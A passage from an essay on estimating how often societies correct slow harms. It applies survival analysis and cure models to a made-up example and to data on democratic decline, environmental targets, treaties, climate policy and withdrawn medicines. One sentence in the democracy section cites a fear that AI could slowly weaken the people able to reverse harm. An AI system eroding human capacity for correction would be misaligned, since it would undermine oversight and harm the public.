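7. Have two people apply the rules separately, and publish the cases on which they disagreed or which they left out as unclear.

Other numbers would work as well, as long as the same ones apply to asbestos, overfishing and the harms that nobody remembers. The ten-year wait in the fifth rule would have kept Chile's inflation off the list of corrections. It also keeps a harm that halved five years ago open, even if everyone expects the improvement to last. To avoid shifting baselines, the researcher should measure a loss such as a shrinking fish stock from the oldest reliable record.

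The rules leave some room for judgment, for example about what damage is comparable to 1,000 deaths, or whether a fall in smoking was deliberate when it came partly from taxes and partly from millions of people deciding to quit. Knowing what result the researchers hope for could bias the two people applying the rules, so ideally one of them should not know.

The researcher can publish one main set of rules and still try others. Two standards of value, two units, three starting points, three tests and three time limits make 108 combinations, and a computer can calculate the rate for each once someone has coded the cases. If most of the 108 rates fall between 35 and 45 percent, the choices hardly matter, but if the rates range from 10 to 80 percent, nobody should quote a single rate without stating the choices behind it.

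### Harms that are still open when the count ends

Any list of recent harms will include some that societies have not corrected yet but may correct later. Statisticians call these cases censored. They are very common in medical studies of survival after a diagnosis, because many patients are still alive when the study closes. According to Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a patient can also be censored if the researchers lose contact or if something else happens to the patient that makes further follow-up impossible. Records of slow harms have the same gaps. A government may stop publishing its pollution figures, or the people suffering from a harm may all move away.

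A made-up example shows why open cases need special treatment. Of ten harms, societies corrected four, after 10, 20, 30 and 50 years. The other six were still uncorrected when the researcher last checked, after 15, 25, 40, 60, 60 and 60 years.

Someone who looks only at the corrected harms will conclude that societies correct 100 percent of slow harms, in 27.5 years on average. Dividing the four corrections by all ten harms gives 40 percent. That is a much better estimate of the share that societies correct within fifty years, but it is too low because three of the harms have not had fifty years yet. Leaving those three out gives 4 out of 7, or 57 percent, which is too high because it removes recent harms only if they are still uncorrected. The harm that took 10 years to correct may have begun just as recently as the one that is still uncorrected after 15, yet only the uncorrected one is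 left out.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. They wrote about "death", but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that the word can stand for any event that researchers cannot observe in every member of a sample. Here the event is correction, so longer survival means that a harm persisted for longer before it was corrected.

The method divides the fifty years at each correction. The researcher counts the harms that were uncorrected and still under observation just before that correction, then calculates the share that remains uncorrected after it. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of all harms that are still uncorrected. If d of n harms are corrected at some point, the running product is multiplied by 1 − d/n. The calculation for the ten harms is below.

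| Years | Harms still open and observed | Corrected | Share that stays uncorrected | Running estimate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 49% |

Only 8 harms remain under observation at year 20, because societies corrected one at year 10 and the researcher's information on another ends at year 15. By year 50, societies have corrected an estimated 51 percent of the harms. The median time to correction is therefore 50 years, nearly twice the 27.5-year average for the corrected harms. Clark and colleagues note that researchers seldom use an average for data of this kind, because a few very long times distort it.

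In effect, the method gives each harm a weight of one tenth. When a harm drops out of observation at year 15, the method divides its tenth equally among the 8 harms still open. It does the same when harms drop out at years 25 and 40. The last correction, at year 50, counts for about 16 percent of all harms because it also stands in for some of the harms that the researcher could not follow that long.

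Here is how the answers compare.

| Method | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Corrected harms only | 100% |
| Corrected harms divided by all ten | 40% |
| Leaving out open harms followed for under 50 years | 57% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate by year 50 | 51% |
| Corrected harms divided by all, with five unnoticed harms added | 27% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate by year 50, with five unnoticed harms added | 30% |

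The last two rows assume five more harms that nobody has noticed or corrected, and the last row also assumes that each has lasted 60 years. Kaplan and Meier's method can adjust for harms with incomplete histories, but not for harms missing from the list, so their number would need a separate estimate. In this example, adding the five missing harms changes the answer by more than choosing between 40 and 51 percent does.

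Because there are only ten cases, the usual margin of error around the 51 percent is also wide, from about 14 to 88 percent. The estimate becomes less certain over time as fewer harms remain under observation, so Clark and colleagues suggest that researchers consider cutting their graphs short. The calculation also treats corrections as independent events. The evidence is even weaker if a single wave of lawmaking ended three of the four harms, as happened with several kinds of pollution around 1970.

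### Whether open cases have the same prospects

The 51 percent depends on the assumption that harms still open when observation ends are as likely to be corrected later as those the researcher keeps following. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that, in patient studies, those who drop out must have the same future risk as similar patients who stay, or the estimate is biased.

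When a harm is open only because it began recently, the assumption means that new harms resemble old ones. But new harms may be corrected faster, because governments now have environmental agencies and better instruments, or more slowly, if governments have already dealt with the easy harms. The assumption is more doubtful when a record breaks off for another reason. A government that stops publishing figures on a harm often has something to hide, and a country whose statistics collapse in a civil war is unlikely to be correcting much.

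Clark and colleagues say that losing a few patients does little damage to the estimate. But three of the ten harms drop out before year 50, so the extremes are worth checking. The share corrected by year 50 is 40 percent if societies correct none of those three by then, and 70 percent if they correct all three. These limits hold however likely societies are to correct the open cases, and 51 percent is a reasonable guess between them.

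A harm can also end in a way that rules out correction, as when a fish stock goes extinct or the last speakers of a language die. The researcher should count such a case as a permanent failure, not treat it as open and redistribute its weight. If the harm at year 15 ended this way, it keeps its weight of one tenth, and the estimated share of harms corrected by year 50 falls from 51 to 46 percent.

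### Harms that societies never correct

So far the calculation has said nothing about what happens after fifty years. Perhaps societies would correct every harm if they had long enough, and perhaps some harms are beyond correction. Medical statisticians have been working on a similar question since the 1940s, because some patients recover for good and will never relapse. Their answer, which they call a cure model, divides the patients into two groups. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, set out the formula. Applied to harms, it becomes

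S(t) = m + (1 − m) × U(t)

Here S(t) is the share of all harms still uncorrected after t years, m is the share that societies will never correct, and U(t) is the share of the correctable harms still uncorrected after t years. Over time, U(t) falls to zero and S(t) falls to m. A larger m is a good outcome in medicine, but here it means that more harms are never corrected.

Political scientists have used models of this kind too. *Splitting It Up* (Andreas Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes software for them and applies it to military coups, to which some countries may be effectively immune. Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian reversals and democratic consolidation* (2008) uses the approach to separate secure democracies from those that have survived so far by luck. He found that economic development affected whether a democracy became secure, but not how soon an insecure one fell. Similarly,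 the factors that make a slow harm correctable may differ from those that make its correction quick, and an average time to correction would combine their effects.

*Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) cautions that judging by eye whether a curve has leveled off can overstate m, the share of harms that are permanent. For the ten harms here, the estimate stays flat at 49 percent from year 50 to year 60, which might suggest that about half of all harms are permanent, but that stretch covers only three harms.

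Two accounts fit the ten example harms about equally well. In one, societies can correct every harm, and each has a 1.1 percent chance of correction every year. In the other, 40 percent of harms are permanent and the rest have a 2.5 percent chance every year. The data are only about 1.4 times as likely under the first account, which is almost no evidence for it. Both accounts predict slightly less correction by year 50 than the Kaplan–Meier estimate, but the difference is well within the estimate's margin of error. Their predictions diverge only later.

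| Account | Corrected by year 50 | By year 100 | By year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent harms, 1.1% a year | 42% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% permanent, 2.5% a year for the rest | 43% | 55% | 60% |

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain why observation has to continue until practically every case that can have the event has had it. Before then, a case that is still open might be permanent or just slow, and the data can't show which. They describe a seven-year leukemia trial in which no patient had a relapse or other failure for more than a year before the end, and the survival curve was clearly flat. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling, and there was no sign of where it would level off. They also cite a check on six cancer trials, which found that early estimates from such models could differ meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

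*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* includes a test of whether observation has gone on long enough. It divides the share of correctable cases still open at the end by the share of all cases still open, and the result should be below 0.05. On the account with 40 percent permanent harms, the result after 60 years is 0.41, and it would take about 153 years of observation to get below the limit. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) proposes comparing the level at which the Kaplan–Meier estimate ends with the value of m in the fitted model, since a large gap suggests that the study was too short. For the ten harms, the estimate ends at 49 percent, and the best-fitting value of m is zero if correctable harms have the same chance of correction every year, so the gap is about as large as it could be.

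Few slow harms have 150 years of good records, and societies have changed so much in that time that the oldest cases may be a poor guide to new ones. Researchers can therefore estimate the share of harms that societies correct within fifty years far more reliably than the share they will ever correct.

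## Declines of democracy, with failures counted

The decline of democracy is one harm for which political scientists have a nearly complete list of cases, including those nobody reversed. The list comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to its data on 202 countries and territories, judging, for example, whether elections are fair and whether the government censors the press (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). V-Dem scores countries every year whatever happens to them, so a democracy that collapsed is as likely to be in the data as one that recovered.

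Many of these declines are slow harms. An elected government can spend a decade bringing the courts, the press and election officials under its control, which weakens the people who could undo the damage. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will have a similar effect. Other declines, such as military coups, are sudden, and most of V-Dem's figures combine the two kinds.

### How V-Dem identifies a decline

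V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index scores countries each year from 0 to 1. A country scores high if all adults can vote, elections are free and fair, the winners really govern, and people can speak, publish and organize. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024) set out rules for identifying sustained changes in these scores and found 680 from 1900 to 2019, including both rises and falls.

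V-Dem calls a sustained fall in its democracy index an autocratization episode. An episode starts with a drop of at least 0.01 in one year and counts only if the total fall is at least 0.10. It is over once the index rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without a change as large as 0.01. Its end date is the last year with a drop of at least 0.01.

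If a country scores 0.70, loses 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 in successive years, and then stays at 0.59, V-Dem records a three-year episode because the total loss is 0.11. V-Dem cannot declare the episode over until the score has stayed at 0.59 for five years. If the last drop had been 0.03, the total would have been 0.09 and V-Dem would have recorded no episode.

V-Dem made the rules strict to avoid mistaking noise in the experts' scores for a decline. As a result, some real declines are missing. A country that slips from 0.85 to 0.76 does not appear because it fell by less than 0.10. A country that loses 0.009 every year for thirty years ends up 0.27 lower, but it does not appear either because it never drops by 0.01 in a single year. The most repressive countries, such as North Korea, already score so low that they cannot fall by 0.10.

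A slow decline can take years to become large enough to count. Cambodia became less democratic a little at a time over the last decade, but the total decline was large enough to count only with the data for 2025. V-Dem then dated the start of the episode to 2015. A count made in 2020 would have missed it.

These gaps could bias the correction rate in either direction. Countries may recover easily from small losses, in which case including them would raise the rate. But a decline too gradual for the index to register may also be too gradual to provoke much resistance.

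The scores also depend on experts' opinions. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, note in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that most measures of democracy rely at least partly on subjective judgments. An expert who scores the 1930s today knows what later happened to each country. If that knowledge leads experts to give lower scores to the early years of governments that later became dictatorships, declines that ended in dictatorship will cross the threshold more easily than declines that did not, and the correction rate will look too low.

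### How often countries reversed the decline

Zambia is an example of a recovery in the data. President Michael Sata, who took office in 2011, restricted freedom of assembly and expression, and the decline continued under his successor, Edgar Lungu. Then the opposition won the 2021 election and the index rose steeply. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) treat such a fall and rise as one event, which they later named a U-turn. The rise must total at least 0.10 and begin no more than five years after the fall ends.

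The journal version of their study (2025) covers 1900 to 2023 and finds 102 U-turns among 198 episodes, or 52 percent. Over the last 30 years the share is 73 percent. The country regained roughly its earlier level of democracy in 70 of the 102 U-turns and ended up higher in 22, so 90 percent of U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level.

The 2024 working paper, with data to 2022, counted 98 U-turns among 204 finished episodes, or 48 percent. The newer count covers an extra year but has fewer episodes, probably because V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years with every release. In the typical U-turn described in the working paper, the index fell by 0.24 over about three years, stayed low for two or three more, and took nearly four to climb back.

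V-Dem treats a country as having regained its earlier level if its final score is less than 0.10 below that level, so one that fell from 0.60 to 0.30 and recovered to 0.51 qualifies. Of the 98 U-turns in the working paper, 54 began in autocracies, which had no democracy to restore, and 48 ended in autocracies. A dictatorship that becomes more repressive and then returns to its usual level can count as a U-turn.

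Outsiders brought about some of the recoveries. The number of countries going through a U-turn rose from 1 in 1928 to 13 in 1944, largely because Germany and its allies had occupied democracies that regained their institutions after liberation. Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in 1990, is in the data for the same reason. Nord and colleagues intend the recovery in a U-turn to be a response to the decline, through protests, elections or the ruler's own mistakes. They acknowledge that they cannot show this link for every case and rely on the five-year limit to make it likely.

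### The five-year limit and the open episodes

The limit can put similar episodes in different categories, as it does in Argentina. The generals seized power there in 1966 and again in 1976, and each time they ruled for about seven years. The first episode counts as a U-turn because five years passed between the last drop in the index and the first rise, but the second doesn't because six years passed. Nord and colleagues also exclude Ghana, where a coup at the end of 1981 led to a decade of stable military rule before democratization began in 1992.

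They call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election in that time, and they report that changing their settings did not alter the results much. But because of the limit, the 48 percent that do not make a U-turn include countries that restored democracy later, such as Chile after Augusto Pinochet. A thirty-year limit would give a higher correction rate.

The working paper's 48 percent also leaves out 40 episodes that were still open, or censored, at the end of 2022. If none of them becomes a U-turn, the rate is 98 out of 244, or 40 percent. If all of them do, it is 57 percent.

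The open episodes affect the recent figure far more, because almost half of the episodes since the mid-1990s were still open. Of the 46 that had finished, 32 were U-turns, or 70 percent. Depending on how the 40 open ones end, the overall rate could be anywhere from 37 to 84 percent. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of the 40 could become U-turns if the trend continues, which assumes that the open episodes will become U-turns as often as the finished ones did.

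V-Dem closes an episode of decline when a country's index rises by 0.03 in a year, so a sharp recovery ends the episode at once. If the country settles into autocracy instead, V-Dem closes the episode only after five years without much change. A count made at any given time will therefore tend to include the latest quick recoveries and leave out the latest failures.

The 2026 report has examples of this delay. It removes 11 countries from the list of ongoing declines. Among them, Comoros stopped declining in 2020, and Bangladesh and Tanzania in 2021, all at low levels of democracy. In South Korea, Gabon and Lebanon, where democracy has improved, the decline ended only in 2023 or 2024. Slow recoveries can also be counted late. In the 2022 data, Slovenia and Bulgaria had begun to recover but had not yet gained enough to count.

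### Declines that began in democracies

V-Dem's *U-turns*, a January 2025 policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, finds 99 declines that began in democracies from 1900 to 2023, 64 of them since 1994. It leaves out autocracies that became harsher, so its count suits the question of whether people can save a democracy.

Countries halted the decline while still democracies in only 9 cases, or 11 percent of those with a known outcome. In another 46 percent, the country became an autocracy and then returned to democracy. Together these come to about 57 percent.

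*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) had already divided resilience into two stages: avoiding decline, and avoiding breakdown once a decline has started. It found that democracies had been good at avoiding decline since 1900, though less so after the Cold War, but bad at avoiding breakdown once they were declining. It counted 59 declines since 1993, in which 36 democracies broke down, and concluded that about one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. The brief repeats the figure of roughly 80 percent breaking down, although its own count of nine survivors implies nearly 90 percent.

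Defenders of the argument from corrected harms say that a slow harm gives people time to act before the worst happens. Most declining democracies had years of warning, but in about eight or nine cases out of ten people did not stop the decline in time. The higher figure of 57 percent comes mostly from repairs made after the breakdown, so it is relevant to another harm only if people can still repair that harm after it has run its course.

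The first stage partly offsets this. According to the brief, 54 percent of democracies have had no decline since 1994, and in some of them people probably stopped a would-be autocrat before the index fell by 0.10. Such successes are missing from the 99 cases. The 54 percent is not a correction rate either, because it includes countries like Switzerland that may have faced no serious threat.

The recent rate also depends on which cases are counted. Since 1994, democracy has returned in a U-turn after 54 percent of breakdowns, but after only 42 percent of all declines that began in democracies, including those that never led to a breakdown. Nord and Lindberg write that these recoveries are becoming more common. Their number may be rising, but their share of declines has not grown, since it was 46 percent for the whole period since 1900.

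According to the brief, no democracy has regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Many of the U-turns followed short episodes, such as India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977 or the Turkish coup of 1980. If the same pattern holds for gradual harms generally, a recovery rate that combines coups with slow erosion will overstate how often slow harms are corrected.

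However, declines that last more than ten years are the ones that earlier resistance failed to stop, so they may have been the hardest to reverse from the beginning, and time itself may not be what prevents recovery. Nord and Lindberg advise acting within one electoral cycle of the start, which is sensible either way but would help less if the long declines were harder to reverse from the beginning.

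### Whether the recoveries last

A U-turn counts as a success even if the country relapses the following year. V-Dem's data include five U-turns in Argentina between 1930 and 1974. After each of the last four, a new decline began within about two years, and V-Dem recorded it as the start of another episode. A country that swings back and forth can therefore add a success to the count each time it recovers.

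*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that nearly 90 percent of democratic recoveries since 1994 did not last, whereas most earlier ones did. The paper uses V-Dem's data and counts only U-turns that brought a country back to democracy, with an index of at least 0.5. It counts a recovery as failed if the index fell more than 0.05 below its regained level within five years.

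Their accepted manuscript lists 21 recoveries since 1994, of which two lasted, and gives this as 10.5 percent, though two out of 21 is 9.5 percent. According to a note, five of the 21 were completed only in 2022, when the data ended, so it was too early to judge them. Without those five, two out of 16 lasted, or 12.5 percent. Even if all five last, the share would be only a third. The manuscript's 81.8 percent for the earlier period does not match any whole number of its 19 cases, so the size of the drop since 1994 is uncertain.

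The two recoveries that lasted were in Malawi and Mali, but neither country was still a democracy in the sixth year. Mali had military coups in 2020 and 2021.

The test is strict. A country that climbs from 0.30 to 0.60 and slips back to 0.54 fails it, even though it has kept four-fifths of its gain and is still a democracy by the essay's own definition. V-Dem would not record that slip as a decline, because its threshold is 0.10. Anyone using the result needs to know how many of the failures were slips like this and how many were collapses.

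Bianchi and colleagues give reasons to expect relapses. Autocrats leave behind loyal judges and officials that law-abiding successors cannot simply remove, and successors may enjoy the extra powers they inherit. Sri Lanka elected Maithripala Sirisena in 2015 on a promise to limit the presidency. In 2018 he dismissed the prime minister and tried to give the job to Mahinda Rajapaksa, the former president he had defeated. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, also cites the overly strong powers that new leaders inherit. Bianchi and colleagues name Brazil and Poland among the recoveries that observers have overrated, but according to V-Dem's brief both avoided a breakdown, so they should not be in a count of democracies that collapsed and came back.

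V-Dem's researchers have moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. They write in the 2026 report that Zambia, once a favorite example of recovery, "illustrates how fragile U-turns can be." But the two sides are mostly answering different questions. V-Dem asks how many declines turned around, while Bianchi and colleagues ask how many recoveries lasted. V-Dem therefore counts a case as corrected when the index has risen again, whereas Bianchi and colleagues do so only if the country is a democracy and has held its level for five years.

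The two results can therefore both be true. If democracy returned after 54 percent of breakdowns since 1994, and between an eighth and a third of those returns lasted, then about 7 to 18 percent of breakdowns led to a lasting return. This is only an approximation, because the two groups of cases don't match exactly, but it is far below 73 percent.

Democratic recovery looks more common under a more lenient test. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) listed 32 hopeful turning points from the previous ten years, including elections that removed a backsliding government and cases where courts or crowds blocked a leader's attempt to extend their power. Fourteen of them, or 44 percent, had led to significant democratic progress. Most of the others were followed by neither progress nor decline, and a few by marked decline. The researchers chose cases for the turning point and then looked at what followed,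 so the list includes cases that led to no progress.

### The latest figures

*Democracy Report 2026* lists 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. Ten of those 18 were making U-turns, including all three that were new to the group. Of the 44 in decline, 28 had started as democracies, and 15 of those had already broken down. Eight of the other 13 had joined the list only in 2024 or 2025, so they were early in the process.

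Of the 44 current declines, 20 followed a recent period of democratization and were linked to it. These 20 are undoing recent gains, which supports the view that such gains are often temporary.

The number of declining countries is down from a peak of 50 in 2021, but the report warns against reading much into this. Some countries, such as Russia and Turkey, left the list because their rulers had finished building stable autocracies.

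Comparing V-Dem's lists from consecutive years gives a small test of the kind described earlier, in which a researcher fixes the list before knowing the outcomes. Of the 45 declines that V-Dem had listed as ongoing a year earlier, the 2026 report keeps 34 and drops 11. V-Dem regards four of the 11 (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea) as good news. Five stalled at a lower level of democracy, and two, Sierra Leone and Sudan, were so close to the threshold that they moved off the list without any clear change. Four out of 11 is much lower than 73 percent, but the sample is tiny and comes from a single year, and several of the dropped episodes had ended years before V-Dem could close them.

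The table gives the rates that follow from the main definitions.

| What counts as corrected | Which cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Index begins a sustained rise within five years of the fall's end | Finished declines, 1900–2023 | 52% |
| Same | Finished declines, last 30 years | 73% |
| Same | All declines since the mid-1990s, including those open in 2022 | 37–84% |
| Country halts the decline while still a democracy | Declines that began in democracies, outcome known, 1900–2023 | 11% |
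| Democracy breaks down, then returns in a U-turn | Declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46% |
| Either of the previous two | Declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | About 57% |
| Index stays within 0.05 of the regained level for five years | Returns to democracy since 1994, leaving out the five too recent to judge | 2 of 16 |
| Significant democratic progress | Hopeful turning points over ten years | 14 of 32 |

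## Environmental goals, treaties and medicines, with failures counted

Few slow harms have a record as complete as the one for declining democracies. But governments and regulators also draw up lists, such as those of environmental goals, climate policies and newly approved medicines, before anyone knows how each item will turn out. Following up every item on such a list means counting the failures too. Such counts have produced success rates from 0 to 75 percent, with both extremes coming from the same list.

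### Ninety environmental goals

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2012) chose 90 of the most important environmental goals that governments had agreed on internationally and assessed progress on them. Its fifth *Global Environment Outlook* reported significant progress on only four: ending the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, removing lead from fuel, improving access to better water supplies, and increasing research on reducing marine pollution. It reported some progress on 40 goals, little or none on 24, and further deterioration on eight, including the state of coral reefs. According to the United Nations record of the press conference, the agency could not assess the other 14 for lack of data.

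The agency found significant progress on four of the 90 goals, or 4 percent. If governments had also made significant progress on all 14 unassessed goals, the share would be 20 percent, but that is unlikely, since a government working hard on a goal usually has some reason to measure the results. The four goals with significant progress and the 40 with some progress together make up 49 percent of all 90, or 58 percent of the 76 that the agency could judge.

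These figures count progress on goals, so they don't measure how often societies correct harms. Ozone depletion and lead in fuel were harms, and deliberate action greatly reduced the pollution behind both. But the goal of increasing research on marine pollution can be met while the sea gets dirtier. The 40 goals with some progress include expanding national parks and other protected areas, which may not save the animals in them. Several goals can also concern the same harm, so one failure can be counted several times.

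The assessment found more progress on goals with specific, measurable targets, and it recommended setting more such targets. Clear targets may well help, but governments may also be more willing to accept a measurable target when they already expect to meet it. In that case, the same pattern would appear even if targets made no difference.

### The Aichi biodiversity targets

In 2010 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature, met in Aichi, Japan, and set 20 targets, most of them for 2020. The treaty's secretariat later divided the targets into 60 elements. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2020) reported that governments had achieved seven elements and made progress on 38. On 13 they had made no progress or the situation was getting worse, and the secretariat could not judge the other two.

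The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) counts a target as achieved only if governments achieved every element of it, and as partially achieved if they achieved at least one. By this rule, they achieved none of the 20 targets and partially achieved six. The success rate for the decade is 0 percent if only fully achieved targets count and 30 percent if partially achieved ones count too. Measured by element, it is 12 percent for those achieved and 75 percent for those with at least some progress.

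The six partially achieved targets concern invasive species, protected areas, a treaty on genetic resources, national plans, knowledge sharing, and funding. Governments can do much of this by passing a law, publishing a document or spending money. The targets on extinction, overfishing and habitat destruction are not among the six.

One target that governments missed was to at least halve the rate of loss of natural habitats, including forests. A 40 percent cut would have missed the target but still saved a great deal of forest. Even if governments had met the target with a 50 percent cut, forests would have kept shrinking every year. Governments can therefore reduce a harm and still miss their target, and even meeting the target does not prove that they corrected the harm.

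The scores also draw on governments' reports on their own performance, which gives governments an opportunity to overstate it. In 2022 the same countries adopted 23 new targets for 2030, and the outcomes are not yet known.

### Treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed research on whether treaties among more than two countries achieve their aims. As their colleague Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine. They analyzed 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labor, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain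 the estimate is).

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by only a few countries also seemed to work better than those with hundreds of parties.

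The exception for trade and finance provides little evidence about slow harms, since most of those treaties are not meant to correct one. Their members also tend to gain directly from complying, which may be why, according to Poirier, these treaties worked with or without enforcement. One of them, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with a large fall in child labor, but that would not count as a correction because it was not the treaty's purpose.

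The reviewers averaged results within each policy area and did not count individual successes and failures, although the review's title suggests that most treaties fail. An average can hide a few treaties that worked very well. If one treaty in five cuts a harm in half and the other four do nothing, the average cut is 10 percent, which could easily be indistinguishable from zero in noisy data. The ozone treaty could therefore be an enormous success in a group with no measurable average effect.

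The 53 treaties are not a random sample either. They are the ones, out of more than 250,000, that researchers chose to study and could find numbers for. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied" to show positive effects. Those are very different conclusions, and readers cannot tell from the average which one applies to a particular treaty.

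The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of the treaties studied, and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they faced few consequences for breaking them. That is possible, but nearly every country has ratified this convention, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with members.

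A new method can also reverse a finding about whether a treaty worked. Earlier research had found that the 1985 Helsinki protocol had no effect on sulfur dioxide and that the 1988 Sofia protocol reduced nitrogen oxides only a little. An analysis published by the London School of Economics re-examined both, along with the 1991 Geneva protocol, and concluded that the three air pollution protocols had directly led to sizeable reductions. A review that relied on the earlier research would have counted the Helsinki protocol as a failure.

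Studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations, and the attention they attract, may change behavior more than the law does. If so, a study that starts when the treaty becomes law uses an already improved situation as its baseline and will underestimate what the treaty achieved.

Success rates for existing treaties leave out the treaties that governments never managed to conclude. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes how UN talks on plastic pollution collapsed in Geneva in August 2025, for the second time. Because there is no plastics treaty to study, this failure does not lower the success rate of treaties. That rate will therefore exceed the rate for all the problems that governments have tried to solve by treaty.

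### Climate policies

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) starts from emissions, whereas researchers usually start from policies they already consider important. It uses a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Those countries produced 81 percent of the world's emissions in 2019.

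The researchers divided each country's carbon dioxide emissions into four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport) and built a model to predict emissions from income, population, weather and each country's own trend. A computer program then searched for sudden falls in emissions between 2000 and 2020, relative to a control group of countries, without information on when policies had begun. The researchers then checked which policies had started or become stricter within about two years of each fall.

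The study found 69 large falls, averaging 19 percent, and 63 of them had at least one policy close in time. The share of policies that worked is not simply 63 out of 1,500, or 4 percent, because about 70 percent of the matched falls had two or more policies close in time. In Britain, for example, emissions from electricity dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government had set a minimum carbon price, subsidized renewable power, tightened pollution standards and announced the end of coal power. The data cannot show how much each policy contributed.

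The method also cannot detect small effects. Emissions had to fall by at least 4.5 to 13 percent, depending on the sector and the group of countries, for the method to detect the change, so a policy that cut emissions by 3 percent looks the same as one that did nothing. The most recent policies had little or no time to show results before the data ended in 2020.

Counting sectors instead of policies gives a clearer denominator. Forty-one countries with four sectors each make 164 sectors. The 69 large falls over two decades occurred in at most 42 percent of these, since some sectors had more than one.

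The match between falls and policies is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1,500 policies average about nine per sector in each country over 25 years. If they were scattered at random, a five-year window around any date would have a more than 80 percent chance of containing at least one. Real policies cluster in certain countries and periods, which lowers that figure, but some of the 63 matches are probably coincidences. The evidence for the falls themselves looks stronger, because Stechemesser and colleagues obtained similar results with other statistical methods.

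The search also found successes that researchers had rarely studied, including most of the policies behind the 21 falls in developing and transitioning economies. A list of effective climate policies compiled from published evaluations would have missed them, so selection by researchers' interests can hide successes as well as failures.

Even the successes fall far short of correcting climate change. The 63 falls in emissions total between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the estimated gap between the world's promised emissions and a safe path in 2030 is 23 billion tonnes. Stechemesser and colleagues calculate that if all 41 countries matched the average success in every sector once before 2030, they would close 26 percent of that gap.

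### A list of withdrawn medicines

Regulators keep good records of medicines, so researchers can compare a list of known cases with a cohort, a group they define at the start and follow whatever happens to its members.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists medicines that companies or regulators took off the market because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The list was compiled from World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, and 114 of the cases involved deaths. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence available was case reports (doctors' accounts of individual patients).

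For the medicines on the list, the median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years. Only 43 of them left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. Withdrawals were rarest in Africa, where many countries have weak regulators, so a drug that European regulators had judged too dangerous could stay on sale there.

A list of drugs withdrawn in at least one country cannot show how often regulators withdraw harmful drugs, because it omits those that stayed on the market everywhere. A collection of corrected harms likewise cannot show how often societies correct harms, because it omits the uncorrected ones.

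Trends over time can also mislead. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner someone reported the side effect and the sooner the drug was withdrawn. They think better monitoring probably explains most of the faster reporting. But a drug launched in 1960 could get onto the list of withdrawn drugs after fifty years on the market, while one launched in 2003 could get onto it only if it was withdrawn within about ten. Recent drugs on the list would therefore have short delays even if monitoring had not improved. The median time from launch to withdrawal was 10 years for drugs introduced after 1960 and 18 years for the whole list, and this effect could account for part of the difference.

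### Following every new drug

In 2017 Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues published a study of all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, following them until February 2017 (HealthDay, *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*, 2017). According to The Hospitalist, they counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent warning on a drug's label), or a safety communication from the agency.

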